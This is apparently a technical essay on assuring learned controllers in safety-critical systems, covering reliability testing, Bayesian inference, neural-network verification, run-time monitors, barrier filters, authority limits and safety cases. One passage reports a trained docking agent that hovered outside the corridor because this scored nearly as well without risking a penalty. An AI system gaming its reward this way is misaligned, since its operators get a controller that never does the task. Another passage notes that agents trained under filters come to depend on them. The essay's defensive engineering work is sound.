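Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered conventional software with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that failure rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure if they tested one unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once.

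Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after testers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output doesn't help much either, because the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

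Testing can't establish that versions fail independently at the required level either. If versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and share a fault that appears once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has about a 92% chance of revealing no shared failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. The same mistake is easy to make with models trained on the same data.

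Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less ambitious targets or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. Their argument is about what tests can demonstrate and doesn't imply that software is unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. But these methods depend on engineers understanding how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers have to rely on tests of outputs for learned components, and that these tests give very low confidence.

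Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor begins with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with test results. An assessor who treats all rates as equally plausible will find that, after t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is

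t / (t + s)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. Showing that it is much more reliable than that requires either a much longer test or a better reason to trust the software before testing starts.

### Adding prior evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use such reasons without claiming more than they know. They state only the beliefs that evidence supports, then look for the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

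Let p be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the software has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the assessor claims nothing about the failure rate, λ. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t + s))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt)]

The conservative answer is the lowest value that any failure rate λ can produce. The worst λ is intermediate, because a very high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test and a very low one would seldom cause a failure afterwards. The table compares this method with that of the assessor who treats all rates as equally plausible.

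| Belief before testing | Chance of surviving a period as long as the test | Chance of surviving a period one-tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally plausible | 50% | 91% |
| 50% confidence in no dangerous fault | At least 83% | At least 97.4% |
| 90% confidence in no dangerous fault | At least 97.4% | At least 99.6% |

Operators can use the last column by expanding in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide the equivalent of only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. A regulator initially needs confidence in only a few aircraft for perhaps six months. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence to support flying a larger fleet for the next six. A utility could extend the use of a learned controller from one substation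 to many in the same way, although a serious failure at the first substation might still be unrecoverable.

These results depend on how well the prior is justified. If a model is already known to make dangerous errors in 1% of cases, an assessor cannot start with 90% confidence that it makes none. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists suitable evidence for a prior, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process and team. Learned components often lack detailed code analysis. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, notes that AI methods are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so other arguments are needed.

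A small difference in the assessor's stated beliefs can also greatly change how much testing is needed. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor wants about a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially considers every failure probability equally plausible, 4,602 successful demands are enough. If the assessor specifies only the total probability in each of three broad ranges, with totals that match those initial beliefs, 46,861 are needed.

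One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad cite research showing that, after the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start the test again from zero. In the simple model with only p, any failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, because the assessor has ruled out perfection and has no other belief about how bad the software might be.

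Tests must also provide independent evidence. A simulated grid that runs for 8,064 five-minute steps has not passed 8,064 independent tests, since each step begins where the last ended. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapt the conservative method to this problem. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

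Evidence from an earlier setting can still be useful after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence that the vehicle is reliable enough is 84.4%. Including 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 89.9%. More old scenarios would add little, because the increase is limited by how sure the assessor is that the old evidence still applies.

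For targets near 10⁻⁹, the conclusion has to depend mostly on the prior, as Salako and Muhammad acknowledge. The method lets assessors state their assumptions explicitly and check the consequences, but it can't replace missing evidence.

### Testing faster than real time

A simulator running 1,000 times faster than reality on each of 1,000 computers could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. Testing time also depends on how often the system makes decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected testing time before the first failure at their ten-hour target, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. It is 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, but only 1.3 years for one that decides once a day. They warn that systems that decide less often usually need more computing time per decision, and that testers must also determine whether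 each answer was right.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making rare events common in the simulator, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the change. For example, a learned grid controller might be dangerous only when a line and a sensor fail in the same hour. If each fails in one hour out of 1,000, independently of the other, both fail in one hour out of a million. If the controller mishandles 10% of those hours, its failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 10,000 hours of ordinary simulation have a 99.9% chance of showing no controller failure.

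If testers instead make each event occur in half of the simulated hours, the two coincide in a quarter of them. The controller fails about 250 times in 10,000 hours. Since the combination is 250,000 times more common than in reality, the estimated rate is

(250 / 10,000) / 250,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

with a statistical margin of about 12% either way.

Suppose that once every 100,000 hours an ice storm brings down a line and freezes a sensor at the same time, and that the simulator leaves this out. The dangerous combination then occurs 11 times in a million hours, and the true failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The simulator still gives 10⁻⁷, plus or minus 12%. A hundred times as many runs would shrink the margin to about 1%, but the estimate would still be one-eleventh of the true rate. Separate records of line and sensor failures would not expose the mistake, because ice increases each total by only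 1%.

Real simulators have similar gaps. For example, InnoCube's simulator did not include the reaction-wheel problems. Testers can look for gaps by comparing simulated and real behaviour during normal operation, but they may miss a mechanism that appears only in emergencies.

Testers can also use an optimisation program to search for scenarios that make the system fail, as Tjhay and colleagues did with corrupted grid measurements. A search is good for finding faults to fix, but it doesn't produce a failure rate because it favours unusual cases. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have missed the failures.

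### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a given set. This is easy for the bearing model described earlier, because its estimated chance of failure always rises with vibration. A single calculation at 5 millimetres per second therefore proves that the model will estimate at least a 98% chance of failure for every higher reading.

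Neural networks are harder because their outputs can rise and fall. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a network with two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. The proof works if the tool splits the problem at x = 1, because y equals x below that point and 1 above it. But each extra unit can double the number of cases.

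Much of the early research used ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original decision table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a tool that avoided splitting most of these cases. It proved, for example, that networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs that violated some other properties.

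Later tools can prove most of the same properties in seconds, and the leading ones can handle some networks with millions of weights. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though many of the test cases for it allowed only a few pixels to change. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty because a tool has to consider both states only for units that could be either on or off across the chosen inputs. A small network with a wide range of inputs may therefore be harder to verify than a large one with a narrow range.

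If each weight takes 32 bits, InnoCube's network has about 26,000 weights, roughly twice as many as one ACAS Xu network, so its size alone would not prevent verification. Language models are much harder to verify, both because of their size and because engineers would struggle to define mathematically the set of all maintenance reports, or what counts as a safe summary of one.

Proving that each of a network's outputs satisfies a reasonable rule does not prove that the system is safe, because a sequence of those outputs can still lead the aircraft into danger. Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), examined how the networks' advice and the aircraft's motion affect each other over time. Even assuming perfect sensors, an immediate response to each instruction, and another aircraft that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

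The proof also does not protect against faulty inputs. A network that responded perfectly to Hitomi's false rotation estimate would still have spun the satellite. The proof applies only to the version that engineers verified, so a compressed network or one with a flipped bit may behave differently. It also does not cover inputs outside the verified set, although a run-time monitor may be able to detect them.

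The requirements may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft failures to mistakes in requirements, and give the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. The aircraft's MCAS software was rule-based, and its designers had not dealt adequately with a fault in a single sensor measuring airflow angle. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. Verification is most useful for a narrow, physically important property, such as a limit on how fast a controller may close a valve.

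### Operating experience and near misses

A national grid with one control centre provides only one year of operating data per calendar year. If a learned controller ran the grid for ten years without causing a blackout, the 95% upper limit on its blackout rate would be one every three years and four months. Devices at 5,000 substations could together provide about 44 million hours of operation in one year. If none failed, the limit would be 7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but those hours would not be independent because the devices would share the same weather and often the same software.

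Satellite fleets supply far more decisions. Starlink made 355,848 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. If none ended in a collision, the upper limit on collision risk is about eight in a million per manoeuvre, almost 30 times SpaceX's threshold for moving a satellite. Showing that the risk is below the threshold would take 10 million manoeuvres without a collision, or ten years at a million a year. Even this record would not apply to a learned replacement for SpaceX's fixed decision rule. Most other spacecraft are built in small numbers and provide much less evidence.

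Near misses are more common than disasters and therefore easier to count. The 22 unsuccessful avoidance events in SpaceX's latest filing amount to about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. An engineer could detect a doubling of that rate within months, while a doubling of the collision rate might go unnoticed for years. Turning near misses into a rate of disasters requires another number:

rate of disasters = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

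The second factor is often a guess. The formula also leaves out disasters that happen without an earlier near miss, such as when a fault first appears during a severe storm.

Near misses are useful only if somebody records them. If a grid controller makes ten dangerous recommendations and a dispatcher rejects them all, none of them will appear in the outage record. Managers might then use that record to justify removing the dispatcher. A log of rejected recommendations would show how much the controller depended on human correction.

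The log also needs enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two unnecessary interventions and misses two real dangers. A log that lists only "four failures" does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad found that even attempts to use such coarse data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example log includes the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision.

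Sometimes the correct answer is hard to establish even with a full log. If a car brakes and no collision follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Satellite avoidance manoeuvres have the same problem, since nobody can observe the pass that would have occurred if the satellite had stayed on course. Engineers can reconstruct that pass from the satellite's earlier orbit and later tracking of the other object, but only if the operator kept the data from before the manoeuvre.

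## Monitors and fallback controllers

When engineers can't show that a learned controller will almost never fail, they can still try to keep its failures from doing serious harm. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor overrides the untrusted controller before the system leaves a safe region. Engineers then need much less evidence about the learned controller, as long as they can verify the monitor and the fallback controller.

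### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, a design for trying out new control software on a running system. An advanced controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes an action. A monitor predicts where the action would take the system and checks whether a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it to safety from there. If it could, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

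The monitor checks only whether an action is safe, so a docking controller that wanders about wasting fuel will pass as long as the spacecraft could still stop in time. The monitor works the same way whatever kind of controller it supervises. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, an account of US Air Force research, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) note that the controller could be a neural network, a conventional program or a human operator. They describe spacecraft safe mode as a rudimentary form of run-time assurance.

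### A docking example

Suppose a spacecraft is 50 m from a space station and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second. At closing speed v and braking rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It can therefore stop within distance d only if

v ≤ √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 m/s

At 1.5 m/s the craft would need 112.5 m to stop. It has not touched anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. A monitor therefore has to check speed and distance together, because one that waited for the craft to get dangerously close would intervene too late.

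If braking starts only after a delay, τ, the craft covers an extra distance vτ, and the condition becomes

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The table gives the highest safe speed at 50 m under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|
| Full braking starts at once | 1.00 m/s |
| The craft coasts for 10 seconds before braking | 0.90 m/s |
| The faulty controller accelerates towards the station at 0.01 m/s² for 10 seconds before braking | 0.81 m/s |
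| Braking starts at once, but the thrusters give only half their normal force | 0.71 m/s |

The monitor needs to use the lowest speed that engineers consider plausible, so doubts about the hardware slow every approach, even when nothing goes wrong.

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) applies the same braking formula to a simulated craft that flies around another to inspect it. The monitor enforces other limits at the same time, such as keeping the battery charged and not pointing a sensor at the Sun. The craft must also stay on a path that would not cause a collision within 500 seconds if its thrusters stopped working.

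For simple motion like this, engineers can write down the safe region as a formula before the flight. Otherwise, the monitor can simulate the trusted controller from each new position and check that it stays within the limits. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explains that simulation is often easier to set up, because it is hard to find a precise formula that is not too cautious, but takes more computing during operation.

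### Control barrier functions

Switching to a different controller can be abrupt, and it abandons the task even when a small correction would be enough. A common alternative adjusts the proposed action only as much as necessary. It relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that remains, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. After t seconds, h is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which never falls below zero. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

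For the docking craft, h can be the difference between the speed limit and the actual speed:

h = √(2ad) − v

At 50 m the limit is 1 m/s, and it falls by 0.01v every second as the craft moves closer. If u is the acceleration towards the station, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − v) − 0.01v

The table assumes that the thrusters can produce at most 0.01 m/s² in either direction. A negative number means that the craft must brake.

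| Closing speed | Highest allowed acceleration if α = 0.01 per second | Highest allowed acceleration if α = 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0 | No restriction |
| 0.8 m/s | −0.006 m/s² | No restriction |
| 0.95 m/s | −0.009 m/s² | −0.0045 m/s² |
| 1 m/s | −0.01 m/s² (full braking) | −0.01 m/s² (full braking) |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large α lets the learned controller run uncorrected for longer. With a large α, however, a small error in the measured speed can put the craft over the limit.

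A badly chosen h can give false assurance. If h were the distance to the station, the condition would be v ≤ αd. With α = 0.1, this would allow 5 m/s at 50 m, although the craft would need 1,250 m to stop. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with one of the conventional controllers they tested in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. That controller's constraint covered only position, and it reached a point where it could not stay out of the forbidden zone without exceeding the thrust limit. The barrier in their own filter accounts for this limit.

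Switching suits some limits, such as fuel use, better than a barrier does. A barrier on fuel use would allow less and less thrust as the tank emptied, and could leave the craft unable to move away from danger. In a simulation in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), a switching monitor instead sent the craft, before it reached the fuel limit, to an elliptical path around its target where it could stay without using fuel.

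### What the filters achieved in simulation

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of docking with and without a barrier filter. The controller, a neural network trained to imitate an ideal solution, had to fly around a forbidden sphere of 5 m radius and stop 3 m beyond its surface. In 24 trials with randomly chosen training settings, every controller that flew without the filter entered the sphere, and every controller that flew with it stayed out. However, none of the 24 learned to dock reliably, and the filter did not correct that.

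With the filter on, a language-model agent then found much better training settings. Engineers retrained the controller ten times with these settings and tested each copy from 128 starting points. No copy entered the sphere, and each docked successfully in at least 80% of its runs. Even if all 1,280 runs were independent, they would only support an upper limit of about one violation per 430 runs. The simulator also used the same equations of motion as the filter, so the test could not show what happens when those equations are slightly wrong.

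Meinert and colleagues used a more realistic simulator that included orbital disturbances missing from the filter's equations. A neural network trained only to imitate a conventional predictive controller left its approach corridor and failed to settle at the planned stopping points. A network with safety-aware training and a barrier filter stayed inside the corridor and took a slightly longer path than the controller it imitated. The comparison covers one starting position. It also changes both the training and the filter, so it does not show how much the filter alone contributed.

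The filter took little computing time. On a desktop computer, the conventional controller sometimes took 125 milliseconds to choose a command, longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The filtered network took at most 18 milliseconds on the desktop and 33 milliseconds on a small microcontroller.

A filter can also work with controllers that are not learned. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026) describes a simulated robot that captures a tumbling satellite. Its conventional controllers broke the safety limits, but the filters kept the robot within them. The researchers had turned off the controllers' own constraints, so the test shows that the filters can correct unsafe commands but gives little evidence of how often a normal controller would need correcting.

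### Dependence, delay and unknown probabilities

An agent trained with a filter can come to rely on it. If the filter prevents every crash, training does little to teach the agent to avoid one. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with various filters and settings, and concluded that training with run-time assurance always carries this risk. Hobbs and colleagues report that penalising the agent each time the filter intervenes can help. They also propose an interface that lets operators turn off individual safety limits, which would be especially risky if the agent had come to depend on them.

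Another approach is to build the limits into training and fly without a filter. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCoCaT* that filters need more computing power than very small satellites can spare. Meinert's microcontroller test weakens this objection, at least for a filter with only a few constraints.

Arora and colleagues tested three trained controllers in simulated docking of a small satellite. The first, an ordinary controller, complied with the limits 83.9% of the time. The second lost some of its future reward whenever it broke a limit. It complied 97.1% of the time but entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of runs and never completed the task, because hovering just outside earned almost as much reward without risking a penalty. The third also received a separate reward signal for being in the correct docking position. It completed 79.4% of its runs, with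 94.5% compliance. Most of the drop in compliance involved keeping the target in view, which the researchers treated as a less critical limit. Compliance rates in the nineties are still far below what is needed when a failure can't be undone.

Filters can cause similar delays. *Spacecraft Safe Robust Control Using Implicit Neural Representation for Geometrically Complex Targets* (2025) acknowledges that a filter that prioritizes safety can't always guarantee that the craft will reach its target. Waiting is usually acceptable for a docking craft with enough fuel, but not for a lander.

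A barrier filter's guarantee is also conditional. The craft will stay safe if the filter's model of it is right, but the guarantee doesn't include a probability that the model is right. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that such filters don't let a mission designer set a tolerated probability of violation. An assessor who needs a failure rate still has to estimate how often the sensors, thrusters or equations will be wrong.

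One response is to use the filter as a second layer. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), the main controller plans within the safety limits from the start, and an optional barrier filter checks its final command. The filter protects against planning mistakes but helps little if both layers use the same wrong position estimate.

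### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check for signs that the learned component is operating outside the conditions it was trained for. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes between monitors of a model's inputs, internal state and outputs.

The simplest input monitor is a range check. In the earlier bearing example, the training readings ran from 1 to 5 millimetres per second, so a range check would reject a broken sensor that read 0. But it would accept a sensor stuck at 2, even if the bearing was vibrating hard enough to break.

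A better detector checks combinations of readings. Suppose a pump normally uses between 10 and 30 kilowatts and delivers between 40 and 100 cubic metres an hour, with both rising together. A reading of 28 kilowatts and 45 cubic metres an hour is within both ranges, but high power with low flow is unusual and may mean something is blocking the pipe. More complex detectors apply the same idea to images or to values inside a neural network. Engineers can't easily list the normal combinations for these, so the detectors have to learn them from data, which gives them many of the same weaknesses as the models they monitor.

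Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, then report how many unfamiliar ones it misses. For a controller that checks its inputs once a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means 4,320 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a rate of about one in 2.6 million. Engineers could raise the threshold that far, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

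The miss rate also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose. A detector for a pipe-inspection camera may reject every photograph of a street or an animal but accept a new kind of crack, because most of the image still looks like an ordinary pipe. Missing a crack matters far more in a plant than accepting a street photograph, but engineers can measure how often the detector misses new kinds of cracks only if they already have pictures of them.

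Many dangerous inputs look normal. Hitomi's false rotation of 22 degrees an hour was plausible for a satellite. Other inputs are unusual because the situation is an emergency. If a learned grid controller hands over to its fallback whenever the weather is unfamiliar, the fallback has to manage the worst storms, so it needs to work well in the conditions where nobody trusted the learned controller.

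Adelard concludes that operators should not rely heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs for now, partly because all such methods assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in normal operation. Adelard also warns that a model's reported confidence is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it to calculate reliability. A detector can still be useful as a prompt to investigate, as long as safety does not depend on it.

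The operator can sometimes change the surroundings instead. For a vision system that works only in good light, Adelard suggests installing lamps and a light sensor. The sensor is far easier to test than a program that checks whether an image resembles the training set.

### Limits on authority

Engineers can often reduce the danger by limiting what the model can do, which doesn't require judging its inputs or predicting its actions. A model has the least authority when it can only give advice. An advisory system can't move a valve, but Skitka's experiments showed that people may follow bad advice even when the correct information is in front of them. Limiting a model to advice works best when staff have time and a practical way to check the advice.

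A stronger form lets the model choose a setting within a fixed range. A water company might let a learned controller set a pump anywhere between 20 and 60 cubic metres an hour, while conventional software cuts off any command outside that range. Engineers then only have to show that every value in the range is safe.

Monitors also have to check combinations and sequences. Two pumps that each stay below 60 cubic metres an hour can still deliver 120 into a main built for 100. A controller can also switch a pump between two safe speeds every few seconds until it wears out. Adelard notes that a learned component's output can be very sensitive to input noise, which may cause such oscillation. Separate limits on the total flow and on how quickly the setting changes would deal with both problems.

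Limiting a model's outputs to a fixed range makes it safer but less useful. Adelard observes that if every allowed output is safe, a random number generator would be just as safe as the model. The operator still has to show that the learned component does the job better than a conventional one, and the case for using it weakens as the allowed range narrows.

Independent hard-wired protection works even if all the software fails. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a pipe overcomes the force of the spring, whatever the controller commands. Such devices are simple to test, and retraining a model can't change them. But each protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind, at the setting they chose, and usually covers one piece of equipment rather than the whole system.

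Operators can also increase a model's authority in stages. At first it might run in "shadow mode", in which engineers record its decisions but don't connect them to the equipment. This reveals many mistakes at no risk. Because another controller is still in charge, shadow mode can't show how the plant would respond to the model's actions, or how the model would then react. In the next stage, the model might control one pump at one site during working hours. Each stage needs a clear rule for stopping. A new version of the model should go back to an early stage, since Adelard expects retraining to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

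The last resort is to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. This is easiest when a simpler system can already do the learned component's job adequately, as on InnoCube, whose conventional attitude controller remained available. Adelard expects such a backup to be rare for AI in nuclear plants, because engineers would typically use AI only where they couldn't write an adequate conventional program. The fallback would then usually be a person, who needs enough time and recent practice to take over. Staffing also limits this fallback, since a crew that can run five pumps by hand will struggle if forty learned controllers hand over at once.

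### Why docking is the easier case

All these methods require the monitor to have a correct estimate of the system's state and a known safe region. The fallback must work from any state in which the monitor might trigger it, and neither the monitor nor the fallback can depend on the part that has failed.

A docking craft can often meet the first condition, because its distance and speed are measurable and engineers can add a margin for errors. But the margin has to be large enough. If the sensors place the craft 50 m away when it is 45 m away, a monitor with no margin will still allow 1 m/s, and the craft will hit the station at about 0.3 m/s despite braking fully.

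An error can also be missing from the data the monitor receives. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), quadcopter drones copied the motion of a simulated spacecraft. The filter received only the simulated position, not the real drone's, so it could not correct the drone's own errors. The collision-avoidance software on the DART spacecraft had a similar weakness because it used the same faulty position as the controller. A laser rangefinder connected only to the monitor would protect a docking craft much better.

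The safe region is also fairly simple. Six numbers describe the craft's position and velocity relative to the station, and well-known equations predict its motion. Engineers can test the fallback from thousands of combinations of speed and distance. Stopping or drifting away normally leaves the craft in a state it can hold for some time, and the station doesn't move in response. The main exceptions are failed thrusters and empty tanks, so a monitor should reserve fuel and favor paths that stay safe with the engines off.

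The problem is harder when several spacecraft move at once. In the 2023 inspection simulations, a central filter controlling every spacecraft kept them all safe at every point tested. When each spacecraft had its own filter, the group was safe at most, but not all, of the points. The researchers dealt with some conflicts by dropping low-priority limits.

An interconnected grid has thousands of devices with many owners, and no monitor observes or controls them all. The grid's state is also harder to know. In Ohio in 2003, the program meant to calculate it produced no valid results for much of the afternoon. The safe region depends on settings the operator may not know. Some Spanish generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so a monitor based on those rules would have classified some dangerous voltages as safe.

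The fallback is the hardest part, because a grid has no safe off state. Switching off a single generator may protect it while harming the rest of the grid. In the Iberian blackout, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others, and load shedding tended to raise it further. Switching off the whole network protects the equipment but cuts power to hospitals, pumps and telephone masts.

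Even reverting to conventional automation may not help. If a learned controller had been regulating voltage at one of those plants and a monitor had replaced it with the usual fixed-ratio rule, that rule could not have responded to the rising voltage.

Checking each action in advance isn't enough to prevent collapse. The best grid-switching agent tested by Zetto and colleagues simulated its moves before making them, much as a monitor would, but at least 6% of its simulated months still ended in collapse. Such a check can reject a harmful action, but it can't guarantee that a good one will exist at the next step. Redispatch, which changes the output of power stations, could serve as a fallback, but only while enough stations could respond in time.

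Run-time assurance is more promising for individual devices, such as a battery with a learned controller. A simple monitor can keep the battery's charge and temperature within known limits, and the grid can usually manage without one battery. But the fallback can become a common-mode failure. Suppose 1,000 batteries each supply 2 MW to a grid that uses 25,000 MW, and after a faulty update all their monitors, working as designed, shut them down in the same second. The grid loses 2,000 MW, or 8% of its supply. If its inertia constant is 4 seconds, its frequency starts to fall by 0.5 Hz per second.

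For healthy batteries, a better fallback would hold each one's output steady and then reduce it over ten minutes, so that power stations could replace the lost output at 200 MW a minute. An overheating battery would still have to disconnect at once.

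## Safety cases for learned systems

Monitors, fallbacks and limits on authority each deal with particular failures. Before a utility switches on a learned controller, someone must also judge whether these measures together make it safe enough. In many industries that judgement rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

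### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Engineers start with a top claim and break it into subclaims until they can support each one directly with evidence. In the previous section's example, conventional software keeps a learned pump controller's commands between 20 and 60 cubic metres an hour. The top claim might be that the controller cannot burst the main it feeds. Engineers could divide this into the subclaims that every flow in the range is safe for the main and that the software blocks every command outside the range. A hydraulic calculation would be evidence for the first, and test results would be evidence for the second. The argument is the reasoning that connects these subclaims to the top claim.

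A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the safety case. One defeater here is "unless another pump feeds the same main". Two pumps that each stay within their range can still overload a shared main, so the top claim could be false even with true subclaims and flawless evidence. Engineers can change the design, accept the doubt as a residual risk, or refute the defeater by showing that there is no other pump. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

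The Assurance 2.0 method sets a high standard for safety cases. Subclaims should logically guarantee the claim above them, and engineers should accept the conclusion only if they can't think of new information that would change their minds. The method also separates what a test measured from what the operator wants to know. "The detector found all 29 planted leaks" is a measurement. "The detector will find at least 90% of leaks at this plant" is more useful, but it depends on a statistical bound and on the planted leaks resembling real ones. With a learned component, the resemblance is usually harder to establish than the bound.

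### AMLAS and SACE

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages, and engineers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a gap. An invented docking example shows how a hazard to the whole system becomes a requirement on training data.

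The first step is scoping, in which engineers take a safety requirement for the system and work out what the learned component must do to meet it. Suppose a spacecraft approaches a station at 0.9 metres per second, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. If the thrusters can slow the craft by 0.01 metres per second every second, it needs 40.5 m to stop. Starting to brake at 50 m leaves 9.5 m to spare. Engineers might allow 5 m of this for errors in the network's estimate and 4.5 m for a gap of five seconds between usable estimates.

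In the second stage, they turn that allowance into requirements on the model's performance and robustness. The estimate must be no more than 5 m too long, and if the camera takes one picture a second, no more than four in a row may be unusable. The requirement has to cover glare explicitly, because glare from the Sun can spoil every picture for minutes. If 1% of pictures were unusable, the chance that any particular five in a row would all be unusable would be 1 in 10 billion only if the failures were independent, and failures caused by glare are not.

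The third stage concerns data. The pictures must be relevant to this camera and this station, cover every distance and lighting angle the craft may meet, and include enough examples of glare to influence training. The recorded distances must be accurate, because a 3 m error in them would use up more than half of the 5 m allowance. The team divides the data into one set for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see.

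In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and record why they chose that type of model and how they settled its trade-offs. For example, a larger network might estimate distance better but run too slowly on the onboard computer. In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers use data held back for this purpose to check the finished model against each requirement, so good average accuracy would not make up for a failure in glare.

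In the last stage, deployment, engineers test the model on the real hardware as part of the complete system and decide how the system will detect and tolerate the model's errors. They also need to check that the assumptions from earlier stages still hold. For example, evidence about the original network may not apply to a version compressed to save memory.

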